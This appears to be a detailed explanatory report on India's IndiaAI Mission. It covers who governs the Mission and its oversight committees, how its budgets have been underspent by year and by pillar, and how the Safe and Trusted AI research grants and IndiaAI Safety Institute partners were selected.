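# The IndiaAI Independent Business Division: who governs the IndiaAI Mission and how its money is spent

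## What the IndiaAI Mission is and who runs it

The IndiaAI Mission is the Indian government's national programme for artificial intelligence. The Union Cabinet, chaired by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, approved it on 7 March 2024 and authorised spending of up to ₹10,371.92 crore over five years. A crore is ten million, so this is about ₹103.7 billion, or roughly $1.25 billion at that month's exchange rate. The IndiaAI Independent Business Division runs the programme from an office in New Delhi.

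The Cabinet divided the Mission into seven components, according to the announcement on PMINDIA, the prime minister's website. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which is responsible for the Mission, calls them pillars and later gave targets for them in evidence to a parliamentary committee.

- IndiaAI Compute Capacity gives startups, researchers and public bodies access to AI chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs), with a target of 10,000 or more.
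- IndiaAI Innovation Centre supports Indian foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products rest.
- IndiaAI Datasets Platform, also known as AIKosh, offers non-personal datasets, many of them from government departments.
- IndiaAI Application Development Initiative backs AI applications for problems that ministries and states put forward, with a target of 25 projects.
- IndiaAI FutureSkills aims to support 5,000 students and researchers, from undergraduates to postdocs, and to open 200 teaching labs.
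- IndiaAI Startup Financing is meant to reach 1,050 AI and deep-technology startups.
- Safe and Trusted AI pays for tools, self-assessment checklists and guidelines for responsible AI, and is the pillar under which the government launched the IndiaAI Safety Institute.

Compute Capacity has the largest share of the outlay and Safe and Trusted AI the smallest.

### A division inside a government company

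Cabinet set the Mission's purpose and total cost, and decided that it would run through the IndiaAI division under Digital India Corporation (DIC), one of MeitY's organisations. Control therefore passes from Cabinet to MeitY, then to DIC, and then to the division.

Digital India Corporation (DIC) is a not-for-profit company that MeitY set up under Section 8 of the Companies Act 2013, according to its *Organization Profile*. Section 8 companies must have a public or charitable purpose, put any surplus back into their work and pay no dividends. DIC began as Media Lab Asia, a research venture with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and took its present name in September 2017. It now has seven "independent business divisions". One is IndiaAI, and others run the government's semiconductor programme, its language-translation platform Bhashini and its citizen-engagement site MyGov.

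DIC lists these divisions without defining the term, so the best guide to its meaning is an older example, the National e-Governance Division (NeGD), which MeitY created in 2009 to manage projects that put government services online. The Department of Telecommunications' *Filing up the post of Director (Project Appraisal & Finance)* (2021) passed on a NeGD recruitment circular to the department's own officers. According to the circular, NeGD has its own president and chief executive, and its staff are partly private-sector professionals and partly officials on loan from government, initially for two years. The finance director it wanted to recruit would prepare the division's annual budget and see that money reached other agencies on time. On this evidence, an independent business division is a separately managed unit with its own head, staff and budget, inside a company it shares with other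 such units, and it is not independent of the government.

The IndiaAI division is part of DIC, a company, and is not a legal person in its own right. Cabinet created the Mission by executive decision, not through an Act of Parliament, and neither MeitY nor DIC describes the division as separately incorporated. Nor is the division a statutory regulator. Cabinet gave it a programme to implement, but no power to license AI systems or fine anyone. This is easy to miss because MeitY published India's AI governance guidelines "under the IndiaAI Mission", as NeGD's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* put it, but the guidelines came from the ministry, not the division. In December 2025 the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, added to the confusion by describing IndiaAI as a division under MeitY without mentioning DIC.

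The board of Digital India Corporation (DIC) delegates its powers, according to the company's *RTI Disclosure u/s 4*, a statement that India's right-to-information law requires of public bodies. DIC's managing director and the chief executives of its divisions make day-to-day decisions. The head of IndiaAI therefore has authority of his own, within limits that DIC sets in a separate Delegation of Powers document. DIC follows MeitY's instructions and applies central government rules where its own bye-laws don't cover a matter.

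The division has published calls for proposals and invited cloud companies to become approved suppliers under its own name. For agreements, Digital India Corporation (DIC) lists in its *Publication* section a memorandum of understanding between "IndiaAI (DIC)" and UPDESCO, a systems company in the state of Uttar Pradesh. This is consistent with the legal position, in which the division negotiates and DIC is responsible for the signed agreement, though one entry is weak evidence of a general rule. DIC will probably be the contracting party, and a prospective partner may want to ask which delegation authorises the signing officer.

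### Leadership and staff

Saurabh Vijay, a member of the Indian Administrative Service (the senior civil service), has been chief executive since June 2026. He also heads the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), the statutory body that issues Aadhaar identity numbers. IndianMandarins' *UIDAI CEO gets additional charge of CEO AI Mission* (2026) reported on 2 June that he would hold the Mission post as an "additional charge", the civil service term for a second post on top of an officer's main one. He took over that week together with a new chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, a joint secretary at MeitY, according to Asianet Newsable's *IndiaAI Mission appoints Saurabh Vijay as CEO, Sudeep as COO*. No further change had been reported by early December 2026.

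The post had been vacant for about two months. Vijay's predecessor, Abhishek Singh, left after an order of 31 March 2026 made him director general of the National Testing Agency, which runs entrance examinations (*Abhishek Singh of IndiaAI Mission named director general of National Testing Agency*, 2026). Singh too held several jobs at once. At a briefing before India's AI summit of February 2026, he was listed as additional secretary at MeitY, chief executive of IndiaAI and director general of the National Informatics Centre, the government's own IT agency (Digital India, *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to focus on ‘Democratizing AI’*). His posts between 2019 and 2024 included the top jobs at NeGD, MyGov and DIC, according to a SEMICON India biography.

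Officials lower down have also held more than one post. Kavita Bhatia, the chief operating officer before Shrivastava, was also a senior scientist at MeitY. Amitabh Nag, who heads DIC's Bhashini division, also took charge of two of the Mission's pillars, the datasets platform and the application initiative, as ObserveNow's *Amitabh Nag Takes Additional Charge as Director of IndiaAI’s Dataset Platform* reported. DIC itself has had a part-time head. In October 2025 the Department of Personnel & Training (2025) announced that the Appointments Committee of the Cabinet, acting on a proposal from MeitY, had extended the additional charge of NeGD's chief executive as managing director of DIC.

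So the government fills the top posts, and the ministry and the division are less separate than the organisation chart suggests. Singh ran the division while serving as a senior official of MeitY, the ministry that supervises it. Vijay's main post is outside MeitY's secretariat, but his deputy's is inside it. One practical argument for the arrangement is that an official who works in the ministry can help get paperwork processed. But it also means that MeitY is partly overseeing its own officers, and that the Mission's chief executive has another large organisation to run. The ministry tends to take the lead at public events. When the startup Chariot released foundation models that it had built under the Mission, MeitY's most senior civil servant, S. Krishnan, launched them, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

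Below this level the division has more freedom, because it hires for itself. In May, Digital India Corporation (2026) advertised for two assistant managers in IndiaAI's human resources team, whose duties included drafting job descriptions, screening applicants, negotiating salaries and drawing up contracts. Both jobs are temporary and do not entitle the holder to a permanent one. They can end with one month's notice, or immediately with a month's pay. Digital India Corporation (2026) had offered the same terms in January for an assistant manager for Safe and Trusted AI projects. An organisation with a grant that runs for several years may therefore find that its contact person changes.

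MeitY has not published how many people work in the division. DIC's right-to-information disclosure has a heading for a list of employees with their monthly pay, so a formal request might start there. The only indirect measure of staffing is the 1 per cent of the outlay set aside for IndiaAI's overheads and contingencies together, which is ₹102.69 crore over the five years.

### The three bodies above the division

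DIC's board and managing director have authority over the division, and so do three bodies of the Mission, which MeitY described to the parliamentary committee. The description is in paragraph 183 of the committee's 27th report, from March 2026.

| Body | Powers | Timetable | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission Governing Board | Highest executive body of the Mission; takes key decisions, gives guidance, reviews technical and financial activity and suggests measures | Review at least once a year | Not named |
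| Project Review and Steering Committee (PRSG) | Settles what each component must deliver, how, and by what measures of performance; assigns the work to the division or a partner agency; recommends the release of funds | Financial review every half-year | Not named |
| Project Implementation Monitoring Committee (PIMC) | Follows the implementation and progress of every component | Meets as required | Not named |

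Of the three bodies, the PRSG matters most to anyone with a project, because it decides what counts as delivery and makes its recommendation before money is released. The Mission Governing Board ranks higher but is only required to review the Mission once a year. It may meet more often, but annual reviews would hardly let it follow individual grants.

MeitY's account is mostly in the future tense and describes a design more than work done. It is also older than the report's date suggests, since elsewhere in the same evidence MeitY treated 30 April 2025 as a future deadline. MeitY gave no meeting dates or decisions, and the three bodies' member lists and minutes do not appear to be public. DIC states that the minutes of its own board are closed.

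An earlier parliamentary reply was even less informative. In December 2024 Shashank Mani, a member of the lower house, asked whether the government had any mechanism to ensure the effectiveness of the Mission and its financial outlay. MeitY's written reply, *IndiaAI Mission* (2024), said that the IndiaAI division was implementing the Mission and described each pillar's progress, but did not mention any of the three bodies. The bodies may not have started work by then, nine months after the Cabinet decision, or the ministry may have left them out.

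MeitY has been more open than this about the AI Governance and Economic Group, which deals with national AI policy. Its April 2026 order setting up the group lists the members by office. The IT minister chairs the group, the MeitY secretary is its convener, and the members include the government's principal scientific adviser, its chief economic adviser and the secretaries of several departments. The group is separate from the Mission Governing Board, and nothing in MeitY's description of the Mission gives it a role in deciding grants.

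The division's chief executive answers to DIC's managing director and board through the company, and to the Mission Governing Board and the PRSG through the programme. MeitY has not explained which side prevails if they disagree, and the published rules do not specify it. The conflict may never arise, because many of the same officials sit on both sides.

### One project from proposal to payment

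For example, a university team might want the Safe and Trusted AI pillar to pay for building a tool that tests recruitment software for bias.

The team may propose the project when the division issues an Expression of Interest, a public call in which organisations submit ideas or offer to become partners. The division's staff handle the submissions. In January 2026, DIC sought an assistant manager to "receive, evaluate and present" proposals and prepare recommendations for the leadership. For some calls, outside experts screen the entries. In the Mission's innovation challenge for applications, committees of ministry representatives and specialists cut more than 900 entries to 30.

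Approval is the first step that MeitY has left unclear. The Mission Governing Board takes "key decisions", but MeitY has not said whether a single grant counts as one, or above what sum it would. The PRSG fixes deliverables and assigns responsibility for the work, which is close to approval but not the same. The division's chief executive has delegated powers under DIC's rules and may well approve smaller projects alone. Before doing much work, an applicant can reasonably ask the division which of the three will decide and how long the decision will take, since DIC sets no general time limit and leaves the timing to the authority that approves each project.

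If the team wins, the PRSG sets its milestones and measures of success, reviews the finances every six months and recommends the release of funds. MeitY did not tell the committee who signs the payment order. At NeGD, a sister division, the finance director's duties include paying other agencies from the sanctioned budget. The IndiaAI division probably also makes its own payments once MeitY has supplied the money, though this is an inference from NeGD, not a published rule.

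Division staff track the team's milestones and report to their leadership, while the PIMC follows the pillar as a whole. The team learns from the half-yearly PRSG review whether it is likely to get more money. MeitY has not published the penalty for a missed milestone or said who would decide on one.

DIC has a grievance officer who takes complaints by post or email, but MeitY described no way for a losing team to appeal a selection decision. DIC's right-to-information disclosure doesn't help teams compare results either. The company entered "Not Applicable" under the headings for grants to institutions, eligibility rules and beneficiaries of subsidies, although its IndiaAI division runs a scheme that covers up to 40 per cent of eligible users' computing costs. Anyone looking for winners' names has to check MeitY's answers in Parliament. The December 2024 reply, for instance, lists the first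 eight projects of the Safe and Trusted AI pillar.

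## Following the money from approved outlay to cash received

The university team's bias-testing tool would draw on the smallest of the Mission's seven pillar budgets. In December 2024 a member of the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, asked how the Mission's money was being used. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's written reply, *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), divides the outlay as follows.

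| Component | Outlay (₹ crore) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Compute Capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| IndiaAI Innovation Centre | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| IndiaAI Startup Financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| IndiaAI FutureSkills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| IndiaAI Application Development Initiative | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| IndiaAI Datasets Platform | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
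| Total | 10,371.92 | 100% |

Safe and Trusted AI has about ₹4 crore (roughly $500,000) a year for all its projects. The allowance for overheads and contingencies is five times as large.

MeitY gave Parliament the same breakdown in 2026, although some targets had grown. *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026), the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's review of the ministry's budget, reports MeitY's evidence that the FutureSkills target was 13,500 students and 570 teaching labs, up from 5,000 and 200. FutureSkills is also funded for eight years rather than five, so part of its ₹882.94 crore can be spent after the rest of the Mission has ended.

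### The yearly budgets

The outlay is only a ceiling, and the money comes from yearly budgets that run from April to March. Each year has a budget estimate, set in advance, and a revised estimate, which corrects it during the year. Last come the actuals, which are the sums spent. The figures below are from the committee's budget report, in ₹ crore.

| Financial year | MeitY's request | Budget estimate | Revised estimate | Actual |
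|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-25 | 551.75 | 551.75 | 173.00 | 19.24 |
| 2025-26 | 2,000.00 | 2,000.00 | 800.00 | 256.86 (to 31 December 2025) |
| 2026-27 | 2,000.00 | 1,000.00 | Not yet published | Not yet published |

In its first full year the Mission spent ₹19.24 crore, or 3.5% of its original budget for that year. This was only slightly more than the ₹17 crore that MeitY gave DIC that year as general support, under a separate budget line. Spending rose sharply in 2025-26, but after nine months the Mission had spent only 32% of its revised budget of ₹800 crore, which was already 60% below the original. MeitY as a whole had spent 64% of its revised budget by then. To use the rest of its budget, the Mission would have had to spend ₹543 crore in three months, over twice what it had spent in the previous nine.

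The full-year actual for 2025-26 should appear in the February 2027 budget, since the February 2026 budget carried the actual for 2024-25. Until then, press figures need care, because some treat the revised estimate as money spent. India's World's *Budget 2026 and AI* cited reports that about ₹800 crore "was actually spent", and TICE News' *Budget 2026* stated in a heading that 40% of the year's money had been used. By the end of December, about 13% of the original ₹2,000 crore had been spent.

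Even if the Mission spent all of the ₹800 crore for 2025-26 and the ₹1,000 crore for 2026-27, its total with the first year's ₹19.24 crore would be ₹1,819.24 crore, only 17.5% of the outlay after three of five budget years. Spending the rest in the last two years would take nearly ₹4,280 crore a year, more than four times the 2026-27 budget. Moving all of the FutureSkills money to later years would lower this only to about ₹3,830 crore a year.

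### Cash received and subsidy promised

Money goes through more steps between the yearly budget and a payment to a supplier or university, and officials publish figures from several of them. MeitY releases money in instalments to the agencies that run its schemes, after the PRSG's recommendation. Meanwhile, the IndiaAI division can promise support to a project, for example by approving subsidised computing hours. This promise costs nothing until the project uses the hours and the bill is due.

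The best available figure for cash received by the division is ₹400.94 crore as of 9 February 2026. It comes from veda.ng, a personal website, which attributes it to MeitY's 13 February answer to Rajya Sabha question 1668. The division had therefore received 3.9% of the outlay 23 months into a 60-month programme.

It is also about ₹125 crore more than the ₹276.10 crore of actual spending that MeitY reported to the committee up to the end of December. The later date may explain the gap. MeitY told the committee that work had accelerated in recent months, and named the international AI summit it was about to hold in New Delhi as one influence on the Mission's spending. Cash received can also exceed the amount an agency has spent, because the agency may hold a grant for some time before paying anyone. On 3 February 2026, the agencies running MeitY's schemes held ₹2,987 crore in unspent grants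 from that financial year. The committee's budget report has no separate figure for IndiaAI.

Under rules in force since April 2022, if a scheme's annual outlay is above ₹100 crore, any money that agencies have not used by the end of the financial year lapses to the Consolidated Fund of India, the government's main account. MeitY also considers how much unspent money a grantee has before releasing the next instalment. A project that slips from March into April may therefore have to wait for money from the new year's budget, and grantees have little chance of building up a reserve.

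Takshashila, an Indian policy research institution, gave a much larger figure. It wrote in its analysis of the 2026-27 budget that over ₹1,100 crore of subsidy had been "disbursed" under the compute pillar, more than 85% of it for Indian generative AI models. The division cannot have paid out that much if it had received only ₹401 crore for all its work. The figure also conflicts with the budget table in the same analysis, where actual spending for 2024-25 and the whole revised estimate for 2025-26 add up to ₹819 crore.

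The most likely explanation is that Takshashila counted promised subsidies rather than payments. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), the 27th report of the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, gives MeitY's figure of approximately ₹1,085 crore in subsidy "allocated" to users. The two totals are close but not equal, and nobody can reconcile them exactly without a list of awards and payments.

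Sanctioned computing hours are a different measure. The news agency ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reported in August that the government had sanctioned 93.18 lakh (about 9.3 million) GPU hours for 237 projects. Even at ₹323 an hour, the highest chip price that veda.ng quotes, these hours would cost about ₹300 crore before any subsidy. Most of the ₹1,085 crore must therefore be for something else, probably the large blocks of computing time that the Mission gives to developers of foundation models, which would fit Takshashila's 85%.

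None of these figures shows spending by pillar. Rajani Ashokrao Patil, the member who asked the December 2024 question, requested the money's "utilisation across various pillars", but MeitY replied with the allocations. According to veda.ng, the February 2026 answer also gave allocations by pillar but not expenditure. So an outsider can't tell how much of the ₹20.46 crore for safety has been spent, or whether spending on it is ahead of or behind the other pillars.

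### Why so little was spent

The explanation for the first year is that there was little to pay for. When MeitY answered Patil, nine months after Cabinet's approval, the tender for computing suppliers had closed only three weeks earlier, with 19 bids. The ministry was still consulting on how to finance startups and how to build Indian models, two pillars that together had 38% of the outlay. It had only a plan and a list of features for the datasets platform.

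MeitY gave the committee much the same account in early 2026, saying the initial phase had gone into setting up institutions, writing operational guidelines and consulting interested parties. This is believable for 2024-25 but less convincing for 2025-26, because MeitY had seen the first year's results by the time it started on a ₹2,000 crore budget.

Slow procurement is part of the answer for the second year. At the committee's hearing on 24 February 2026, members asked why the purchase of the promised 10,000 GPUs was late. MeitY counted 38,231 chips available to users, nearly four times the target, but the Mission had not bought them. Private cloud companies own the chips and rent them out, and the government pays part of the rent. The government's own equipment took longer. MeitY invited bids in October 2025 for a 1.1-exaflop system (about a billion billion calculations a second) at a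 government data centre, and was still evaluating them when it gave evidence to the committee. ANI listed a system of that size as ordered in August 2026, so most of the bill will probably fall in 2026-27 or later.

Private ownership also helps explain why the number of chips rose so much faster than spending. As veda.ng points out, the companies finance the hardware and the Mission adds a subsidy. Low spending is partly a good result, since the public gets access to chips that the government didn't have to buy. But the subsidy depends on use, and use has been low. The Economic Times, as cited by veda.ng, reported that suppliers had committed 33,099 chips but users were running only 7,418. According to veda.ng, Takshashila had warned in 2025 that difficult eligibility rules would keep use low.

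Computing can't account for the whole shortfall, because 56% of the outlay is for other things. Startup Financing seems the most likely place for a large shortfall. It has ₹1,942.50 crore and a target of 1,050 startups, but the activity that veda.ng found the government publicising was a programme in Europe for ten startups. Takshashila also judged that the pillars other than compute were not getting much funding attention. Without figures for spending by pillar, a large shortfall in Startup Financing remains a reasonable guess.

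The shortfall then affected the next budget. MeitY asked for ₹2,000 crore for 2026-27, and the finance ministry allowed half. According to MeitY, the finance ministry bases such allocations on past spending, existing commitments and the approved outlay. MeitY said it would seek additional money for its schemes during the year.

The semiconductor programme also spent very little in 2024-25, only 17% of its revised estimate. But by December 2025 it had used 67% of its 2025-26 revised estimate, and its budget for 2026-27 rose from ₹7,000 crore to ₹8,000 crore. The Mission's spending had not recovered in this way when the finance ministry set its budget. PRS Legislative Research's *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis* still included both programmes among those that had underused their funds.

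MeitY's priorities may also have played a part. The ministry did not include the IndiaAI Mission when the committee asked for its priority schemes for 2026-27. The five it named were electronic components, semiconductors, research and development, cyber security and the National Knowledge Network, which connects universities and government offices.

### Compute against data

Cabinet gave computing 23 times as much money as datasets. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology heard that computing, skills and datasets were three basic barriers to using AI at scale in India, and recorded that people saw access to data as the most significant. On that evidence, the Mission has put the largest share of its money into a lesser problem. The idle chips support this conclusion, since more computing power does little for a team without suitable training data.

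There are also good arguments for spending more on computing than on datasets. Chips are expensive, while many of the datasets already belong to government departments, where permission, format and staff time are as much of an obstacle as money. The platform had more than 10,000 datasets by February 2026 on its comparatively small budget, although, as veda.ng notes, the count doesn't measure quality. MeitY also made a strategic case for computing, telling the committee that a few countries hold most of the world's foundation models and computing infrastructure, and that India should not be a passive consumer of what they build. Takshashila thinks the subsidy is probably meant to create demand for data centres in India and to make priority uses of AI cheaper.

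The 23-to-1 ratio also exaggerates the difference, because some data work is in other budgets. MeitY's 2025-26 targets for foundation models, for instance, included collecting and labelling data in 12 languages.

The underspending is a better argument for change than the ratio, which doesn't by itself prove that the Mission is unbalanced. Doubling the datasets budget would take less than 5% of the compute allocation, and at the present rate of spending the compute pillar probably wouldn't need that money. It is unclear whether the datasets team could spend twice as much, because MeitY has not published what the team has spent so far.

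### What the parliamentary committee recommended

The committee examines MeitY's budget every year but can only make recommendations. In March 2026 it criticised the ministry, calling it "a matter of concern" that MeitY had failed to persuade the finance ministry to provide the money it needed. It was much less definite about the Mission, and asked for the reasons behind low spending on it, on semiconductors and on manufacturing incentives. ThePrint summarised the findings as a warning about unrealistic budgets and delayed releases of funds.

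The committee noted the 50% cut to the Mission's 2026-27 budget and called the programme vital, but did not ask the government to reverse the cut. It urged MeitY to seek more funds for the ministry's own list of five priority schemes, which did not include the Mission.

In its recommendation on the Mission itself, the committee was worried about hardware prices, delays in global supply chains, the power and water that data centres consume, and a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that serve customers abroad from Indian data centres. It wanted MeitY to consult academics, environmentalists and budget experts, among others.

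The 27th report followed two weeks later and had a much wider scope. In it, the committee asked for progress reports on several parts of the programme and called for more scholarships, fellowships and AI labs, without estimating their cost. It did not recommend a funding figure for the Mission, a different split between pillars or more money for safety. MeitY normally has three months to reply to a committee report. Of the committee's 12 recommendations on the previous year's budget, the government accepted eight and gave interim replies to four.

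### A second phase and a new fund

In February 2026, when most of the first outlay was still unspent, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw presented a broad roadmap for a second phase. Vajiram & Ravi's *IndiaAI Mission 2.0* (2026), a briefing from a civil service exam coaching company, listed Indian foundation models and AI tools for small businesses among the phase's themes. Cabinet does not appear to have approved a second phase by early December 2026. A ₹20,000 crore fund for frontier AI and computing was still under discussion in September. Both are best treated as plans, with no money yet to apply for.

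Outside the Mission, the government already has another large source of money for AI companies, the Research, Development and Innovation Fund. Takshashila describes it as a ₹1 lakh crore (₹1 trillion) scheme over six years that covers AI along with energy, biotechnology and other fields. It lends to fund managers, who then lend to companies at low or zero interest or invest in startups, so it suits a business better than a university team seeking a grant. Its budget for 2026-27 is also ₹20,000 crore. The previous year's budget was the same until the government revised it down to ₹3,000 crore.

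## How safety research projects and institute partners are chosen

The IndiaAI division has run two broad calls for safety research under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar, and all 13 of the pillar's projects came from them. It has also run a narrower call for stress-testing tools, and in 2025 it invited organisations to become partners of the IndiaAI Safety Institute. It does not appear to have named the people who judged any of these applications.

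### From theme to payment

IndiaAI's *Call for Expression of Interest on Stress Testing Tool* contains the most complete rules. It is undated but probably came after the second broad call. The first broad call, MeitY's *Call for Expression of Interest on Responsible AI*, had similar terms.

The division sets the themes but has not explained who chooses them or how. Proposals on other subjects may get no consideration. Under the stress-testing theme, a proposal had to cover at least two of four areas: model behaviour, operations, safety and fairness, and security and privacy. A team with a bias-testing tool for recruitment software could enter it under safety and fairness, but would also need to cover a second area, for example by testing how the software handles CVs that mix two languages. IndiaAI ruled out benchmarks that nobody could reuse and academic concept notes without a usable tool.

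The first call was open for only about six weeks, from 22 December 2023 to 4 February 2024, and the second for two months. IndiaAI encourages joint applications and gives credit for earlier work with the same partner, so a team that starts looking for partners after a call is published is at a disadvantage.

Universities, research organisations, government bodies, startups and companies in India may apply. Academic applicants need a working laboratory, relevant publications and a lead investigator on the regular faculty. Private colleges also need official approval or accreditation. For the stress-testing call, a company had to be at least two years old and not a subsidiary of a foreign corporation, and Indian citizens or people of Indian origin had to hold at least 51% of its shares. Any foreign collaborator needs IndiaAI's prior approval.

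The main document is a form of no more than 15 to 20 pages covering the method, milestones, measures of success and a budget that itemises staff and equipment. Partners must also enclose their agreement on sharing intellectual property. In the stress-testing call, overheads and contingencies could each take up to 5% of the budget and travel up to 10%. Applicants could not use the grant to buy computers or servers, and IndiaAI would not provide computing power. A team that needs GPUs could ask whether it may apply separately for the Mission's computing subsidy.

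The division then rejects incomplete applications and disqualifies those with incorrect information. It has not published who screens the applications or how many fail.

A committee of experts then evaluates the proposals, and may ask shortlisted teams to present their work. IndiaAI published eight groups of criteria:

- fit with the pillar's aims
- innovation and impact
- technical method
- relevance of the data to Indian users
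- collaboration
- feasibility and budget
- milestones and measures of success
- prospects for wider use

It gave no weights or pass mark. It also told applicants that the evaluation would focus on an institution's capability and track record, although most of the criteria are about the project. A new team with a good idea would therefore benefit from applying with an established partner.

Approval is the least documented step. IndiaAI mentions "other proposal Review Committees" for academic applicants, but doesn't give their members, their criteria or how long they take. These committees may include the PRSG, the Mission's steering committee. The list of winners was public about ten months after the deadline in the first round and about eight months after it in the second.

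Under the division's published general terms for grants, the grantee keeps the intellectual property, and government bodies can obtain a free licence for non-commercial use. But IndiaAI may take ownership without compensation "in the interest of Indian sovereignty", a phrase it doesn't define. Equipment bought with the grant belongs to IndiaAI. A grantee can't pass the work to another institution, so the application should include every organisation that will do part of it. The funder also settles disputes about the grant, with the final decision made by the MeitY secretary or IndiaAI's chief executive.

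The grantee receives the money in instalments. It keeps a separate audited account, reports progress and spending at least every six months, sends audited statements every year and returns any unspent money. IndiaAI has not published the size of the instalments or a general rule linking them to milestones.

### The first round

MeitY opened the first call more than two months before Cabinet approved the Mission. The call belonged to an earlier programme, the National Program on Artificial Intelligence, and the Mission later took over its projects. MeitY offered ten themes and planned to support ten projects of up to two years each.

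The themes were machine unlearning (making a trained model forget particular data), synthetic data, algorithm fairness tools, bias mitigation, ethical AI frameworks, privacy, explainable AI, ethical certification, governance testing and algorithmic auditing. The call reportedly drew over 2,000 responses, though MeitY did not include that number in its December 2024 answer to Parliament. MeitY chose eight projects, fewer than one in 250 of the reported responses. In the table, IIT stands for Indian Institute of Technology and IIIT for Indian Institute of Information Technology.

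| Theme | Institution | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Machine unlearning | IIT Jodhpur | Unlearning methods for generative foundation models |
| Synthetic data generation | IIT Roorkee | Synthetic data that makes datasets less biased, and a framework for reducing bias in the machine-learning pipeline |
| Bias mitigation | National Institute of Technology Raipur | Responsible AI to reduce bias in healthcare systems |
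| Explainable AI | DIAT Pune and Mindgraph Technology | Enabling Explainable and Privacy Preserving AI for Security |
| Privacy | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad and Telecommunication Engineering Centre | Robust Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Models |
| Ethical certification | IIIT Delhi and Telecommunication Engineering Centre | Tools for assessing fairness of AI model |
| Algorithm auditing | Civic Data Labs | ParakhAI, an open-source framework and toolkit for participatory algorithmic auditing |
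| Governance testing | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham and Telecommunication Engineering Centre | Track-LLM, Transparency, Risk Assessment, Context & Knowledge for Large Language Models |

Going by these labels, MeitY selected no projects under algorithm fairness tools or ethical AI frameworks, though IIIT Delhi's certification project is about fairness. MeitY has not explained why it selected only eight.

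The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, the technical standards body of the Department of Telecommunications, is a partner in three of the eight projects. MeitY has not described the Centre's share of the work. The Centre could help turn a research method into an official test or standard, which a university would find hard to do alone.

Some of the projects are close to basic research. According to a Press Information Bureau annexure, IIT Jodhpur aims to remove chosen knowledge from open-source generative models while harming their general performance as little as possible. IIT Roorkee is working on bias during model training.

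### The second round

The division opened the second round on 10 December 2024. IndiaAI listed its five themes as watermarking and labelling of AI-generated content, ethical AI frameworks, risk assessment, stress testing and deepfake detection. The round drew more than 400 proposals, which a "multi-stakeholder committee" helped evaluate, according to the Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025). The five winning proposals brought the total to 13.

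| Theme as announced | Institution | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake detection | IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras | Saakshya, a multi-agent framework for deepfake detection and governance |
| Deepfake detection | IIT Mandi and Directorate of Forensic Services, Himachal Pradesh | AI Vishleshak, which detects audio-visual deepfakes and forged signatures |
| Deepfake detection | IIT Kharagpur | Real-time voice deepfake detection |
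| Bias mitigation | Digital Futures Lab and Karya | Evaluation of gender bias in agricultural language models, with public benchmarks |
| Penetration testing and evaluation | Globals ITES and IIIT Dharwad | Anvil, a security-testing tool for language models and generative AI |

About one proposal in 80 succeeded, a much higher rate than in the first round but still low. Three of the five winners work on deepfakes, and the themes announced for the other two don't match any in the call. Those two may have applied under ethical frameworks, risk assessment or stress testing. No winner is listed under watermarking, so it is hard to tell from the results how the division weighed its themes.

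The division later wanted a separate call for stress-testing proposals, perhaps because it had received too few good ones. The number of projects doesn't seem to have grown by October 2026, when the Mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, still counted 13, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026).

### Grant sizes and results

Neither MeitY nor the division appears to have published the size of any of the 13 grants. The pillar's whole outlay is ₹20.46 crore, so the grants average at most ₹1.57 crore each, or less than $200,000. The average must be lower if the outlay also covers guidelines, training or the institute. In the stress-testing call, the division offered at most ₹1 crore for one year.

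At ₹1 crore each, the existing projects would use ₹13 crore and leave enough for about seven more. Shrivastava said the Mission intended to add projects after the institute's "formal constitution", but it can't add many unless the grants are small or Cabinet increases the outlay.

There is little public evidence of what the projects have delivered. The Press Information Bureau's announcement of the second round described what the five winners would do, and Shrivastava gave the number of projects but not the number of finished tools. Timing partly explains this. The division announced the second group only in October 2025. First-round projects had up to two years, so those that began soon after selection should be finishing around the end of 2026. Their final reports, if the division publishes them, would be the first real test of the selection process.

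At the event where Shrivastava spoke, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark. His institute leads two of the 13 projects, so the criticism is harder to dismiss as an outsider's. Most of the projects are meant to produce tools and methods, so the lack of a benchmark doesn't mean that they have failed. But Digital Futures Lab and Karya set out to build benchmarks, and the remark suggests that their work was either unfinished or not widely known a year after selection.

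### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

The government launched the IndiaAI Safety Institute at the end of January 2025. The Mission would "incubate" it on a hub-and-spoke model, according to the launch terms in NeGD (2025). A small central office, the hub, coordinates the universities and companies that do the technical work. These partners join the hub and take up projects under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar.

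IndiaAI gave the institute four tasks: research on tools, benchmarks and ways of measuring risk; India-specific frameworks and guidelines; training; and preparing the country for the next generation of AI systems. In May 2025 it invited partners to help with these tasks, and later extended the deadline from 9 June to 9 July.

Each partner would set up its own "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell". Kumar reported in *India Opens Call for Partners to Build Safe & Trusted AI Ecosystem* that each cell needed an expert leader with more than ten years' experience in AI and at least three technical staff, one of them posted to MeitY in New Delhi. The partner also had to cover at least half of the project's cost from its own resources. A well-funded IIT could probably manage this, but a small non-profit like some of the 13 grantees might not.

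Partners had no guarantee of working on their preferred subject. According to fundsforNGOs' summary of the rules, the institute would divide the work based on each partner's expertise, its detailed proposals, the make-up of its cell and the institute's work plan. Applicants could choose several areas, including safety research, legal frameworks, data standards, and testing and evaluation, but each organisation could submit only one application.

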